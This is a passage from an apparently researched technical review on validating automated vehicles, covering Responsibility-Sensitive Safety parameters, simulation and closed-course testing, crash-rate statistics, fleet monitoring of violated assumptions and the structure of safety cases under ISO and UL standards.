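The reply is right about what the models are for, and it helps defend the Fuzzy Safety Model. A regulator may require an ADS to brake earlier than most people do, but should then say that the standard is no longer what a competent and careful human could achieve. The reply does little to defend the Japanese model, whose standard was too low in three of the events. Olleja also concludes that observed behaviour alone is a problematic basis for the safety targets of driver-assistance systems.

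The same defence works for some RSS parameters. A regulator may require an automated vehicle to respond within 0.5 s and brake at 0.6 g, and it does not matter that many human drivers do neither. The assumption that the lead vehicle brakes at no more than 1 g is different, because a regulator cannot make it true by setting a standard. If the lead vehicle brakes harder, the ego vehicle may hit it.

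The defence is not available for models meant to predict people. Siebinga and colleagues examined one that an automated vehicle could use to anticipate nearby drivers. It assumes that a driver seeks a reward for keeping up speed, staying in lane, remaining on the road and avoiding collisions. An algorithm infers from each driver's recorded behaviour how much weight the driver gave to each aim.

The method produced usable weights for 3,279 of 5,581 lane changes in highD. Each simulated driver was then tested under easy conditions, in the same scene from which the algorithm had learned the weights and with perfect knowledge of where every other car would go. All the human drivers had changed lanes safely, but only 40.2 per cent of the simulated drivers did. Another 18.1 per cent stayed behind the car in front, and the remaining 41.7 per cent either collided (26.7 per cent) or left the road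 (15.0 per cent).

The simulated drivers planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which is about 6 m at the average speed in the data, so the result does not rule out every model of this type. It does show that a model fitted to safe driving can still produce unsafe driving. Siebinga and colleagues therefore recommend checking first whether a model chooses the right manoeuvre, and only then how closely it matches human gaps and timing. An average error in position could hide a collision, because a car that hits its neighbour may be only a metre from the correct path. For RSS, an equivalent check would run the proper response in recorded conflicts and look for collisions before counting warnings.

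### The cost in traffic flow

Parameter values that make a model safer usually lengthen the gap between cars, so fewer cars fit on the road. This works against Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' aim that RSS should not block traffic.

Suppose every car in a lane is 4.5 m long, drives at 25 m/s and keeps exactly the required gap.

| Following rule | Gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, running example with a response time of 0.3 s | 32.7 m | 2,420 |
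| RSS, running example | 40.5 m | 2,000 |
| Two-second rule | 50 m | 1,650 |
| RSS, Intel's default values | 89.2 m | 960 |

The choice of values can thus halve the capacity of a road. These figures are upper limits, since real traffic is never so regular, and they apply to a lane with only automated vehicles. When only a few vehicles are automated, it is more important to know what happens when someone moves into the gap.

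The recordings that Althoff and Lösch analysed give little support to the argument that an automated vehicle should deliberately follow too closely because a safe gap invites others to cut in. Of the drivers who changed lanes, 29 per cent on the highway and 24 per cent on the boulevard moved into a gap that was already too short for a human follower, so following too closely would not have kept them out. Just after the lane change, the new gap was too short for a human follower in 79 per cent of cases on the highway and 48 per cent on the boulevard. For a follower with a reaction time of 0.3 s, it was too short in only 14 and 11 per cent.

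These shares again assume equal brakes, and RSS would class far more of the new gaps as dangerous. Suppose a car cuts in 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle, with both at 25 m/s. The RSS distance is 40.5 m, so the ego vehicle has to respond. If it immediately brakes at 0.6 g while the other car keeps its speed, the gap reaches the RSS distance after 0.7 s, but by then the ego vehicle has slowed from 90 to 75 km/h. Passengers would not accept braking this hard several times on every trip, and a driver close behind might not stop in time.

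Althoff and Lösch consider it unreasonable to brake fully just to restore a safe distance after a reckless cut-in. Braking at a more comfortable 2 m/s² would restore the RSS distance after 1.8 s. This is only about a second longer than with full braking, but for that second the ego vehicle would rely on the other driver not to brake hard.

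## Testing in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads

Recorded traffic shows how people drive when the automated vehicle is absent. A test puts the vehicle, or at least its software, into the situation. In a simulator, engineers can check whether the software responds properly in a very large number of cases, including ones too dangerous to stage. On a closed course, they can test the proof's physical assumptions, such as braking at 0.6 g. Only tests on public roads can show how other people behave around the vehicle and whether the model has left something out altogether.

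### From assumptions to test cases

The car-following example shows how testers turn assumptions into test cases, along the lines of the annex to IEEE 2846. The ego vehicle follows a lead vehicle in a straight lane. The two speeds, the gap, and how hard and how long the lead vehicle brakes can all vary. The ODD and the assumptions set the ranges, for instance speeds up to 25 m/s and braking up to 1 g. Ten values for each of these five quantities give 100,000 combinations, but many are physically impossible. For example, a lead vehicle travelling at 10 m/s cannot brake at 1 g for three seconds, because it stops after one. Testers pick concrete cases from the remaining combinations, mostly near the limit, such as both cars travelling at 25 m/s, 40.5 m apart, with the lead vehicle braking at 1 g.

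Even that case is easier than the formula's worst case, in which the ego vehicle is accelerating. At a steady 25 m/s, the ego vehicle needs a gap of only 33.7 m, so software that wrongly let the gap shrink by 6 m would still pass. The tester cannot order the ego vehicle to accelerate, because its own software controls its speed. In a better test, the lead vehicle pulls away and then brakes hard while the ego vehicle is speeding up to follow.

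Testers can also build scenarios from real manoeuvres. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues, 2022) describes each cut-in or cut-out with up to 19 parameters, taken from four points of the recorded manoeuvre. An earlier method used nine parameters and only the start and end points, and its simulated cars matched the recorded timing less closely. Karunakaran and colleagues then make small changes to a few parameters to produce new scenarios, and grade how dangerous these are by the RSS distance. They use Intel's default values, which require a gap of 89.2 m at 25 m/s, so a dangerous grade may mean only that the gap is shorter than a very cautious standard requires.

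Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a group centred on the University of Michigan, propose in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that an independent body test automated vehicles without any knowledge of their software. One part of the assessment resembles a driving test, with many cases for each skill, graded by how hard the ego vehicle must brake to avoid a collision. For cut-ins, a case that requires less than 0.27 m/s² of braking is trivial and one that requires more than 7.06 m/s² is infeasible. Testers exclude both and sample the range in between, most densely among the hardest cases.

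An advantage of this grading is that it does not depend on the model's assumptions about other drivers. If the lead vehicle brakes at 1.2 g from 40.5 m ahead, the ego vehicle can still stop by braking at once at 4.7 m/s², so the case belongs in the test even though the RSS theorem does not cover it. However, the upper cut-off is rather generous to the vehicle because it assumes a road grip of 0.72, and a car with good tyres on dry asphalt can brake harder than that grip allows.

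In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in a simulator. They ran each of 783 cases three times. The software failed a skill if it collided even once, and it passed 6 of the 14 skills. The table shows some of the results.

| Skill | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
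|---|---|---|
| Follow a lead vehicle | 40 | 0% |
| Respond to a cut-in | 36 | 0% |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |
| Respond to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |

The software did best in the scenarios that formal models cover best, partly because it drove too cautiously. It was ultra-conservative in every run in which the lead vehicle cruised or slowed down, and it overreacted to most cut-ins.

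Liu and colleagues say that a vehicle that passes every case has the skill at a stated level of confidence, here 95 per cent. The calculation assumes that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Their own results give a reason to doubt this, because in a later test Autoware got stuck in a roundabout only when another vehicle entered at one particular relative position. Software can fail one case and pass all the similar ones, so the 95 per cent figure is only as reliable as the assumption behind it.

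### Searching for crashes the vehicle could have avoided

A fixed list of test scenarios contains only the situations its writers thought of. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning algorithm searches for others. At each time step it chooses how pedestrians accelerate and how large the car's sensor errors are, but it doesn't control the car itself. It loses points for every unlikely choice and many more if the run ends without a collision, so it learns to produce the most likely collisions it can find.

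Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that many of these collisions are useless to an engineer. A pedestrian who walks into a stopped car has produced a collision, but nobody can fix the car's software to prevent it. They therefore added RSS to the scoring. At each step the program checks whether the car is making a proper response, and a collision counts only if the car behaved improperly for more than a set share of the run. (For runs without such a collision, the printed formula penalises improper behaviour, which is the opposite of the stated aim. Anyone copying it should reverse the sign.)

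Both versions of the scoring were tested on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, with 1,000 runs each. Under the original scoring, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. Under the new scoring, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision run, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors caused the car not to stop for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it, which is a failure engineers can address.

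RSS classifies collisions by whether the car followed the rules, so a car can comply and still have a collision it could have avoided. For instance, when the lead vehicle brakes at 1.2 g, the search would discard a crash in which the ego vehicle braked at exactly 0.6 g, although slightly harder braking would have prevented it. Discarding such cases makes sense when the goal is to check whether the software meets its specification. Testers who want to learn what happens when an assumption fails should keep them and calculate separately whether any braking or steering within the car's physical limits would have helped.

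Whether a car is at fault under RSS also depends on the parameters. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacted without delay. With a response time of one second, a car would not be at fault for doing nothing during the first second.

### Estimating a crash rate

A search like this cannot measure how often a vehicle would crash, because it makes dangerous situations far more common than they are. The other part of the Michigan assessment corrects for that with *importance sampling*. Simulated traffic behaves naturally until some vehicle could cause a crash. The program then raises the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre and gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate. If drivers make a certain cut-in once in 100,000 opportunities and the simulated drivers make it once in 100, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. The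 program can then estimate the crash rate in natural traffic from the weighted average, without simulating all the uneventful miles.

Liu and colleagues ran Autoware, a research platform for automated driving, for about 3,500 laps in a virtual copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, which has junctions, roundabouts and a stretch of main road. They estimated that Autoware would crash once every 332 miles, compared with about once every 333,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. They say that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. They also gave the software the true positions of all other road users, so the estimate does not account for perception errors.

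The crashes were at least as useful as the rate. In roundabouts, Autoware kept going when it had right of way and reacted to a merging vehicle only once that vehicle was in its path. This breaks the RSS rule that right of way is given, not taken, so checking Autoware's behavior against the rule would have revealed the fault before any test. The long runs also exposed faults that no safe-distance formula covers. Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction because it predicted that a driver facing a red light would keep going. It also got stuck in the roundabout, a fault the developers fixed after the group reported it.

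### Whether the simulated traffic is realistic

Simulation results depend on how realistic the simulator is. Liu and colleagues checked theirs by comparing the crash rate of its simulated human drivers, 2.93 per million miles, with the rate in Michigan's crash records, 3.00 per million miles. Their method adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes resemble real crash statistics, so the close agreement mainly shows that the adjustment worked. Comparing the simulator with crash records from a city not used in the tuning would be a better test.

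A simulator can also reproduce overall traffic accurately while misrepresenting individual vehicles. Suppose ten cars on a real road each leave a gap of 40 m, while in the simulator five leave 20 m and five leave 60 m. The number of cars per kilometre is the same, and the average speed may be too. But half the simulated drivers are far too close by the RSS formula, and the other half leave too much room to test it.

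Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation*, tried to reproduce both traffic flow and individual driver behaviour. They took half an hour of recordings from an automated vehicle on expressways in Changchun, China, and rebuilt the 10 km route in VISSIM, a traffic simulator. They first adjusted how many cars entered from each road until the traffic density and the automated vehicle's average speed matched the recording. They then tuned the driver models by selecting the ten of 20 behavioural parameters that most affected accuracy and searching for their best values with a genetic algorithm. The targets at this stage were the time gaps between cars, the space drivers accept when changing lanes and the number of cut-ins.

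This reduced the total error at vehicle level by 83.5 per cent compared with matching only the traffic flow, according to the results section. The conclusion gives 96.9 per cent, without explaining the difference. Nearly all of the gain came from lane changes and cut-ins. The time gaps between following cars, which matter most to the RSS formula, did not improve significantly. Traffic volume and speed became slightly less accurate, because tuning the drivers disturbed the flow that the earlier stage had matched.

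The remaining errors ranged from 9.0 to 27.4 per cent, large enough to change a safety verdict. If simulated drivers leave a gap of 40.5 m and real drivers leave 20 per cent less, the simulator will show no collisions when the lead vehicle brakes at 1 g. On the road, the ego vehicle could hit the lead vehicle at almost 10 m/s, or 35 km/h. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which a 20 per cent error in reproducing interactions led to an error of up to 135 per cent in the safety estimate. They tuned and checked the simulator on traffic from the same half hour of one afternoon, so it is unclear how well it would reproduce the morning rush or traffic in another city.

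These weaknesses matter because developers rely heavily on simulation. According to Hu and colleagues, 99 per cent of the miles in Waymo's evaluations are simulated.

### Measuring the vehicle on a closed course

To check the response time of 0.5 s and the braking of 0.6 g on a test track, engineers drive the ego vehicle at 25 m/s behind a soft target, brake the target, and record when the target starts to slow and when the ego vehicle's braking reaches 0.6 g. The time between these two events is the model's response time. Measuring only until the brake lights come on would understate it, because the brakes still need time to build up force. If the vehicle is still travelling at 25 m/s when its braking reaches 0.6 g, it should stop within 53.1 m from that point.

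The proof is valid only if its limits hold every time, so an average is the wrong figure to report. If a hundred stops average 0.8 g but one, with hot brakes on a wet patch, reaches only 0.55 g, 0.6 g is not a valid limit for wet roads. Engineers should also look at the spread of the results, not just count passes. Sixty stops between 0.78 g and 0.84 g are much better evidence for a limit of 0.6 g than sixty stops between 0.61 g and 0.95 g, even though all 120 pass.

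Testing a wide variety of conditions on a track takes many runs. Four road surfaces, three states of tyre wear, three loads and three brake temperatures make 108 combinations, and testing each one sixty times would take 6,480 stops. Engineers therefore have to choose the combinations they expect to be worst, and they may choose wrongly.

Track tests usually cover few cases. Liu and colleagues in the Michigan group ran ten with a Tesla Model 3 using Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance system that needs a supervising driver and so is not an ADS. Flat robotic platforms carried a dummy car that turned left across the Tesla's path and a dummy child that walked into the road. Precise satellite positioning let the platforms adapt to the Tesla's actual speed, so each encounter began as planned. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases, but it was driving at 20 mph, where a stop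 at 0.6 g takes less than 7 m. These results do not show that the sensors detect obstacles far enough ahead, or that the brakes stay cool enough, for a stop from 25 m/s.

For tests with heavier traffic, the group drove a real Lincoln running Autoware around the empty track and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. The setup combines real tyres and brakes with as many road users as the tester wants, at no risk to anyone. However, the group again fed object positions directly to the planning software. A response time measured this way omits the time that sensors and perception software need, which the response time in the RSS formula has to include.

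### Testing vehicles separately so that they are safe together

Most tests set one automated vehicle against dummies or simulated humans. Vehicles from different companies may first meet on the road, and the companies may not want to show each other their software. In the paper that criticised IEEE 2846 for not guaranteeing joint safety, Li and colleagues propose that a regulator publish a set of reference vehicles, called the *seed*. Each developer would test only against the seed. The pass mark is meant to be strict enough that any two vehicles that pass are also safe with each other.

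Requiring cars only to avoid collisions with the seed, the reference vehicle, is not strict enough, because two cars that pass this test can still collide with each other. Suppose all cars drive at 25 m/s, 25 m apart, and react in half a second. In an emergency, the reference vehicle brakes at 0.7 g, company A's car at 0.9 g and company B's car at 0.6 g. The reference vehicle can stop behind A's car with 2.4 m to spare, and B's car can stop behind the reference vehicle with 4.9 m to spare, so both companies pass. But if B's car follows A's car, it needs 5.2 m more than it has to stop, and it hits A's car at almost 8 m/s (28 km/h).

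Li and colleagues derive the correct rule for this case. A car passes if it brakes no harder than the hardest-braking reference vehicle and stops in no greater distance than the slowest-stopping one. It may stop in a greater distance if it could still safely follow the hardest-braking car that can exist. A tester can check this without knowing the car's design, provided the test records the smallest gap and not just whether there was a collision. Two reference vehicles in a row end up 12.5 m apart. A's and B's cars both leave less room than that, so both fail.

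A larger seed lets more vehicles pass. If the regulator adds A's car to the seed, cars that brake at up to 0.9 g become acceptable, because every other developer's car must then be able to stop behind a car that brakes that hard. With a small seed, a car has to be compatible with every convention the regulator might still choose.

Li and colleagues also simulated warehouse robots that differed only in when they gave way. Of 256 designs, 38 worked with copies of themselves, but no more than five designs were all compatible with one another. Robots that yielded to the left inevitably collided with robots that yielded to the right. In this simulation, a test that recorded only collisions and delays could not show which designs would work with all later ones, unless the seed had already settled the convention for giving way.

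The idea addresses a problem that single-vehicle testing misses, but it is far from a usable test. The braking example has one lane, one speed and one gap, and Li and colleagues do not settle how to choose a seed for anything more complicated. With a timid seed, the rule would also reject cars for braking too well, which is hard to defend when a child is in the road. Human drivers also don't take such a test, and they will make up most of the traffic for a long time.

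### What mileage can show

The argument that mileage alone cannot prove safety predates most of today's fleets. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no worse than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A year later, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published their figures of 30 million and 30 billion miles, which they based on a higher death rate.

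Such figures are calculated from the chance of seeing no event during testing. If an event happens at an average rate r, that chance is e^(−rn) over n independent miles, hours or braking manoeuvres. For testers to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r, the chance must be no more than 5 per cent, which requires rn to be at least 3.0. So if nothing happens in n trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace the same formula to ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even though no part has failed.

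The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 100 miles and eight hours a day. The final row also uses the 20.6 braking events per hour that de Gelder and Op den Camp counted.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Needed without an event | Time for 1,000 taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer crashes than human drivers in Michigan | 1 million miles | 10 days |
| Fewer deaths than American drivers, at RAND's rate | 275 million miles | 7.5 years |
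| Less than one death in 30 billion miles | 90 billion miles | about 2,500 years |
| Fewer than one in a million braking lead vehicles exceeds 1 g | 3 million braking events | 18 days |

The old argument therefore still holds for very rare deaths, but it is much weaker for ordinary crashes now that fleets exist. Liu and colleagues report that Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in ten American cities by early 2026. Operators can measure crash rates directly from fleets on that scale, but only after the public has taken the risk.

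By the same formula, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent, even if the Tesla's ten cases had been random and independent. The 40 car-following cases that Autoware passed would rule out only rates above 7 per cent.

Several things can make a mileage figure look stronger than it is. The trials have to be independent, and 3 million braking events recorded in one dry month in Phoenix are weak evidence about braking in Boston in January. The confidence level also matters. According to Betschinske and colleagues, an example in ISO 21448 uses only 67 per cent, which lowers the 3 in the formula to 1.1. They also warn against extending a test after an event has made it fail, because that gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Testers who expect an event or two should allow for them beforehand, and allowing for one raises the 3 to 4.7.

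Software updates are another difficulty, because one update can change millions of vehicles overnight. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) examined 51 months of Waymo's reports of human drivers taking over, to see whether reliability grew as the software changed. A rising trend is encouraging, but it may not continue. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each version needs some road testing of its own.

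Road driving also reveals situations that the model omits. In 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. The RSS rules cover how to avoid a collision but not what a vehicle should do once someone is underneath it, so no set of simulated cases drawn from those rules would have included this situation.

### How much driving a proof can save

A safety assessment should take account of any proof completed before road testing begins. Zhao and colleagues do this with *conservative Bayesian inference*. Before testing, engineers state how sure they are that the system meets a strict target, and the method then assumes the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that statement. If they are 90 per cent sure that the vehicle will cause no more than one death in 10 billion miles, they need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to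 become 95 per cent confident that it is no worse than a human driver. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the same two distances.

How much the method reduces the required test miles depends almost entirely on how sure the engineers are at the start. If they are only 50 per cent sure, they still need 273 million miles, which is almost no reduction, while if they are 95 per cent sure, they need not drive at all. When deaths occur, the method can require far more driving than other statistical methods, with 10 to 20 times as many miles in an example with 43 deaths.

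The RSS proof alone cannot justify starting at 90 per cent confidence. It rules out one cause of death as long as its premises hold, so the engineers' confidence cannot exceed their confidence in the sensors, the brakes, the behaviour of other drivers and the completeness of the model. If they guessed about these to reach 90 per cent, they are relying on a guess in place of 206 million miles of driving. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to turn such knowledge into a starting probability, and they recommend assuming no prior knowledge until there is one.

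A better use of the proof is to split the problem. If the ego vehicle keeps to the rules, it can hit the lead vehicle only when a premise fails, so the rate of such crashes is the rate of failures multiplied by the chance that a failure leads to a crash. ISO 21448 allows developers to estimate two such factors separately. Suppose the goal is less than one crash per 100 million miles caused by lead vehicles that brake harder than 1 g. Showing this directly takes 300 million miles without such a crash. Alternatively, 12.3 million miles without any lead vehicle exceeding 1 g would put the rate of exceedances below 3 in 10 million miles. The developer would then need to show that fewer than one exceedance in 30 ends in a crash, which takes 111 successful tests in a simulator or on a track. (Each step here uses 97.5 per cent confidence, because the two chances of error add up.)

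That is a reduction of 96 per cent. The 12.3 million miles also remain useful after a software update, because how hard other people brake hardly depends on the ego vehicle's software. But the 111 tests have to resemble real exceedances in speed, gap and road surface, or the second factor will be wrong. The calculation also does not cover crashes with other causes.

The split works because hard braking is more common than crashes and easy to record. With other premises, such as accurate sensing, the proof changes what the developer must test but doesn't reduce the amount of testing. If the ego vehicle's sensors miss a stopped motorcycle for three seconds, a crash is very likely, so such misses may be almost as rare as the crashes they cause. They are also hard to find, because the log may show only an empty lane. The developer then needs about as many test miles as without the proof, unless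 there is an independent way to find the misses.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to whole journeys. The model, developed at City St George's in London and at Intel, divides driving into eight states by whether the car is at a junction, whether it exceeds 15 m/s and whether it has to brake for a hazard. An accident can begin only in the four states that require braking. Recorded traffic shows how often cars enter each state, and data on perception errors show how long a system overlooks a hazard. For fast driving between junctions, the model uses an average of 0.8 s before the car either detects the hazard or crashes.

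Such a model helps developers see which component contributes most to the risk in which conditions. Its accident rate is still calculated from estimates, and an average of 0.8 s can hide a few hazards that the system never notices. Popov and colleagues argue that confidence before mass deployment has to come from methods that are either mathematically verifiable or need little new driving data. The RSS theorem is mathematically verifiable. The frequencies in their model are not, and estimating them takes a lot of new driving data unless the developer already has good recordings.

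Betschinske and colleagues, funded by the supplier Continental, compared ten ways to reduce road testing, including splitting the problem into parts, using prior knowledge and running simulations. They concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

### Recording violated assumptions in a deployed fleet

ISO 21448 requires developers to keep monitoring a system after release, including whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. For a proved model, the premises form a specific list of what to record. A runtime monitor on every car in a fleet of thousands can log each time a lead vehicle brakes harder than 1 g, the car's own braking falls below 0.6 g when the software has requested more, or a response takes longer than 0.5 s. Most of these events will involve no crash, so the developer learns about a bad assumption long before it shows up in accident statistics.

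The right response depends on whose behaviour broke the assumption. If the ego vehicle braked too weakly, the developer is responsible for the fault and can act at once. The car should keep a longer following distance or leave service until someone finds the cause. If several cars brake too weakly on the same wet road, the value of 0.6 g is wrong for wet roads.

One instance of a lead vehicle braking harder than the safety model assumes may not contradict the developer's safety argument. Suppose the argument allows for one exceedance in a million braking events. The developer would then expect about one a week from a fleet of 1,000 taxis that records about a million braking events a week. Five in a week would suggest that the allowed rate is too low, because the chance of that many would be less than 1 per cent if the rate were right. The developer should first check the recordings, because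 position errors can easily look like violent braking. If the events are real, raising the assumed braking limit from 1 g to 1.2 g adds 5.3 m to the following distance at 25 m/s. This increase is small, so the developer should apply the new limit across the fleet immediately and investigate afterwards.

Each real violation of the proof's assumptions also tests how the car behaves when the proof does not apply. Engineers can replay it in a simulator with a shorter gap or a slower response to see how close it came to a crash. Other developers would also benefit from the recording, because their cars must respond to the same drivers braking ahead.

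A fleet log covers only the roads where the company operates and the vehicles its cars follow. It leaves out any object the sensors missed, unless the car hits it or a second sensor detects it later. A long log without violations is therefore poor evidence about what the car fails to detect, though it is good evidence about how other people brake.

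## Assembling the evidence for an assessor or regulator

A developer who has a theorem, a set of brake tests and a fleet log must still persuade an assessor or regulator that together they show the vehicle is safe enough. Developers usually do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer divides the overall claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a particular proof, measurement or test to support.

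*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a version of the assurance case that adds *defeaters*, objections that the developer must either answer or openly accept as remaining risk. For example, a car on racing tyres that brakes at 1.2 g is a defeater for the 1 g limit on the lead vehicle's braking. The developer can answer it by raising the limit, or keep the limit and state how often such braking is likely to occur.

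### A safety case for one motorway

Nobody could support an overall claim that the ego vehicle does not cause rear-end collisions on this motorway, because "does not" allows no exceptions and "cause" has several meanings. Under RSS, the ego vehicle is not responsible for hitting a lead vehicle that braked at 1.2 g. Under EU rules, however, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations, whoever is to blame. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, warn that engineers, regulators and lawyers need common notions of safety and risk to communicate efficiently.

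A better claim is that, in dry weather and at up to 25 m/s, the ego vehicle hits the vehicle ahead, or is hit from behind after braking unnecessarily, less than once per 100 million miles in total. The table divides this claim into eight parts, using the values from the car-following example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the bounds hold and the gap starts out safe, the ego vehicle does not hit the lead vehicle | Theorem checked in KeYmaera X | Whether the premises are true on this road |
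| 2. The software chooses only accelerations that the model permits | Proof about the code, backed by a runtime monitor | Rounding, faulty computer hardware, and any code outside the proof |
| 3. The ego vehicle responds within 0.5 s and then brakes at 0.6 g or harder | Measurements on a track, with worn tyres and hot brakes | Combinations that nobody tried |
| 4. Lead vehicles almost never brake harder than 1 g | Recordings from this motorway that played no part in choosing the value | Very rare braking, and position errors that look like braking |
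| 5. The sensors detect every vehicle ahead and measure gap and speeds within stated limits | Comparison with independent reference sensors | Causes that make both sets of sensors fail |
| 6. The ego vehicle usually avoids a crash after a close cut-in or when a bound fails | Simulation, with some cases repeated on a track | Whether simulated drivers behave like real ones |
| 7. The ego vehicle seldom brakes hard without need | Simulation and fleet record | How closely other drivers will follow an automated vehicle |
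| 8. Sub-claims 3 to 7 stay true as vehicles, software and traffic change | Fleet record, including monitor alarms | Objects that the sensors missed and nobody noticed |

The theorem directly supports only the first row, but an assessor can use its premises to work out what else to ask for. Most of the next four rows come from those premises, and if the developer had left out the row on sensors, an assessor could find the gap by checking the premises one by one. This check would not reveal a missing row on needless braking, because the theorem still holds when a vehicle brakes needlessly, so somebody has to think of that row separately.

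Chen and colleagues offer a checklist for finding such missing claims. They divide the work into three stages (requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment) and examine people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment in each. Under "measurement", for example, a developer might realise that nobody has calibrated the instrument that recorded 0.6 g. After finding a missing claim, somebody still has to judge whether the evidence for it is strong enough.

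Overall confidence falls as statistical claims accumulate. If a developer is 95 per cent confident in each of the last six rows, the chances of error could add up to 30 per cent, leaving 70 per cent confidence in all six together. To be 95 per cent confident overall, the developer needs about 99.2 per cent confidence in each row. In the formula for tests without a failure, this raises the 3 in 3/n to 4.8, so each such test needs 60 per cent more trials to support the same bound.

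Developers also have to check whether failures in different rows share a cause, as they do with paired sensing systems. For example, a sudden shower could weaken the brakes and make the sensors overestimate the gap at the same time.

### Where combined arguments go wrong

The most tempting mistake is to cite the theorem as proof of a claim about the road. For example, arguing that "the car is formally verified, so it cannot run into the vehicle ahead" skips rows 2 to 5 of the table. A developer can avoid this by stating the theorem's conditions in the claim, as in the first row. An assessor will then ask for evidence that each condition holds.

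Another fault is using the same data to choose a value and to validate it. Suppose a developer records 1,300 braking events, as de Gelder and Op den Camp did, and sets the lead vehicle's limit at the hardest of them. No recorded vehicle exceeded the limit, but the way the limit was chosen guarantees this. Another 1,300 events recorded in the same conditions would have an even chance of including at least one that exceeded the limit, because the hardest of all 2,600 is equally likely to be in either batch.

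Values can also change after the proof and the tests. Suppose a new perception network recognises vehicles more reliably but takes 0.2 s longer, and nobody updates the 0.5 s response time in the software. The theorem holds for any response time, so it needs no new proof. But the track measurement is out of date, and the car follows at 40.5 m when it needs 48.6 m. In the worst case, it hits the stationary lead vehicle at almost 10 m/s (about 35 km/h). A safety case should therefore record which evidence depends on which value, so that engineers know what to repeat.

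The ODD may also include conditions that the data do not cover. A motorway ODD includes the end of a traffic jam, where the ego vehicle at 25 m/s needs 72.4 m to stop. If engineers tested the sensors only behind moving cars 30 to 50 m ahead, they have no evidence for that case. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* suggests how to handle a similar mismatch in fallback systems, such as one that pulls the car over after a fault. It sorts fallback capability into four classes and compares the class claimed from the design with the class supported by evidence for each part of the ODD. If the evidence falls one class short, the developer must qualify the claim, test more or restrict the ODD. If it falls two or more classes short, the claim is invalid there unless the developer changes the design or the ODD.

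In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) find that car makers often leave the safety argument until the end of development. They cite earlier work suggesting that this practice leads developers to build the argument around whatever evidence they already have, a bias the same work links to severe incidents in aviation and elsewhere. In the motorway case, a team with thousands of hours of ordinary driving data might write a long section on smooth following and very little on the end of a traffic jam. Loba and colleagues want developers to sketch the argument in the concept phase, revise it along with the vehicle and keep updating it after deployment. If the team finds early on that nobody knows how to support a claim, it can still change the design.

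### What the standards ask for

Beyond ISO 26262, which deals with faulty parts, these documents cover more of the argument:

- *ISO 21448* deals with hazards that arise from limits in perception, decision-making or specification. A false 1 g assumption is one example, and so is a working camera that cannot make out a motorcycle against the sun. The developer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
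- *ISO 34502* sets out a framework for evaluating safety by scenario. It bears on sub-claim 6, where the developer has to choose which cut-ins and braking manoeuvres to simulate.
- *ISO/TS 5083:2025* brings the other standards together for automated driving, particularly at Levels 3 and 4. According to Chen and colleagues, it treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation.
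- *UL 4600* is about the safety case itself. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes its scope as the vehicle, the infrastructure and the processes around them. It does not prescribe a design or a test method, so RSS would be a permissible basis for a case but not a required one.

Loba and colleagues say that a developer cannot produce a sound argument by collecting the documents that each standard requires. A complete ISO 26262 file and a complete ISO 21448 file could both omit the 0.5 s value that went out of date when the perception network changed, if each team thought the other was responsible for it.

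### Models in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It offers reference driver models as guidance and also contains its own formulas and values, which act as a small public safety model.

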